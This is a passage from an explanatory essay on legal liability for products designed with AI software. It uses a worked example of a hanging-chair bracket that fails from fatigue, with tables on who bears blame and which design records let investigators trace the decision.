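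A program that designs a bracket is usually in neither category. The program isn't a component of the machine, even though the bracket may be essential to the machine's safety. The category for critical infrastructure concerns AI that helps to manage and operate it, so it probably doesn't cover a program that an engineer used before construction. Software that designs implants for individual patients might be an exception, if the software itself counts as a medical device that needs an independent assessment.

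Where the oversight duty applies, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output and override it. Like the tracing condition, this doesn't require them to know what every internal variable means. EU lawmakers have postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

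Italy has gone further on compensation. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by an AI system rights to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and a direct claim against liability insurers. A court might have to decide whether someone hurt by an AI-designed bracket has been "harmed by an AI system".

### A bracket that breaks

Suppose a company starts selling a ceiling bracket for hanging chairs in the EU in 2027. One of its engineers uses a vendor's program with 12 latent variables to find the lightest bracket that can hold 1,200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 120-kilogram person. The stress in the metal must not exceed 160 megapascals. The alloy begins to deform permanently at 240 megapascals, so the safety factor is 1.5. The bracket passes an independent stress analysis and a test with a hanging weight. After eight months, one of the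 brackets breaks, and the person in the chair is injured.

The specification had left out swinging. If a person of weight W swings out to an angle θ from the vertical, the pull on the bracket at the lowest point of the swing is

W(3 − 2 cos θ)

At an angle of 40°, the load is 1.47 times the person's weight. If stress is proportional to load, swinging raises the stress from 160 to 235 megapascals for a person at the weight limit. One swing does no visible damage, because the stress stays below 240 megapascals. But repeated loads can make a crack grow at stresses that metal would easily survive once. At 300 swings a day, the bracket would go through 72,000 swings in 240 days.

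No one needs to understand the latent variables to see what went wrong, because a bracket drawn by hand to the same specification could have failed in the same way. People predictably swing in hanging chairs, so whoever specified the loads can be blamed. That might be the engineer, or a manager who supplied the figures and refused to pay for a test with repeated loads. The manufacturer would very probably have to compensate the injured person, since a bracket that breaks in ordinary use is less safe than people expect. The state-of-the-art defence would fail because engineers already know how to test for fatigue.

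With a different cause, other people might be to blame:

| Cause of the failure | Who had relevant knowledge or control | State-of-the-art defence |
|---|---|---|
| The specification left out swinging | whoever set or approved the loads | would fail |
| The vendor's stress model was unreliable for thin branches, and the vendor did not warn its customers | the vendor, and also the company if it skipped an independent analysis | would fail |
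| A batch of castings contained air bubbles | the foundry and the company's inspectors | would fail if an inspection method could have found them |
| The metal failed through a mechanism that science had not yet discovered | nobody | might succeed |

Matthias's conclusion fits only the case in the last row, where the gap comes from the limits of science rather than from the encoding. Society may still decide that somebody should pay, and a member state that has removed the defence for such products would make the manufacturer pay.

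### The records that trace a decision

To find out which row of the table applies, investigators need evidence from the time of the design. The North Carolina guidelines call for records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of AI tools and validation procedures. For the bracket, a useful set would be:

| Record | What it can establish | What still needs an explanation or further analysis |
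|---|---|---|
| Training data, with their sources and range | whether the bracket was unlike the examples | whether the unusual shape caused the failure |
| Versions of the model, simulator and optimiser, with random seeds | whether somebody can repeat the search | why the search favoured this shape |
| Objective | what the engineer told the program to improve | whether saving weight created the weak point |
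| Constraints and loads | whether anyone included swinging | whether including it would have prevented the break |
| Latent values | which point in the latent space produced the bracket | what each value does to the shape |
| Exported geometry | whether the broken bracket matches the approved design | why stress was highest where the crack began |
| Tests and simulations | which conditions the company checked, and the results | how the bracket behaves in other conditions |
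| Approval, with names, dates and reasons | who decided, and on what evidence | whether the decision was reasonable |

The record of constraints would show that nobody had considered swinging, and the approval record would show who accepted that specification. A court could settle much of the case from these two records and the broken bracket.

The company also needs to know why the bracket failed so that it can decide whether to recall its other products. If the crack began because the branch was thin, every bracket with a similar branch is suspect, but if it began at an air bubble, the problem may be limited to one batch. To find the cause, engineers would examine the fracture surface and run a new stress analysis of the exported geometry. The latent values would matter mainly if the company wanted to know whether the program tends to produce such branches. Even then, an engineer could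 decode a thousand nearby designs and measure their branches without interpreting the latent variables.

The latent values are useless without the version of the decoder that produced the bracket, and a vendor that runs its software online may replace the decoder several times a year. Under the new directive, people can bring claims up to ten years after a product goes on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The company therefore has to store the geometry in a format that other programs can read, and should have a contract that requires the vendor to archive the old decoder. If the company can't produce the evidence when a court orders disclosure, the court may presume that the bracket was defective.
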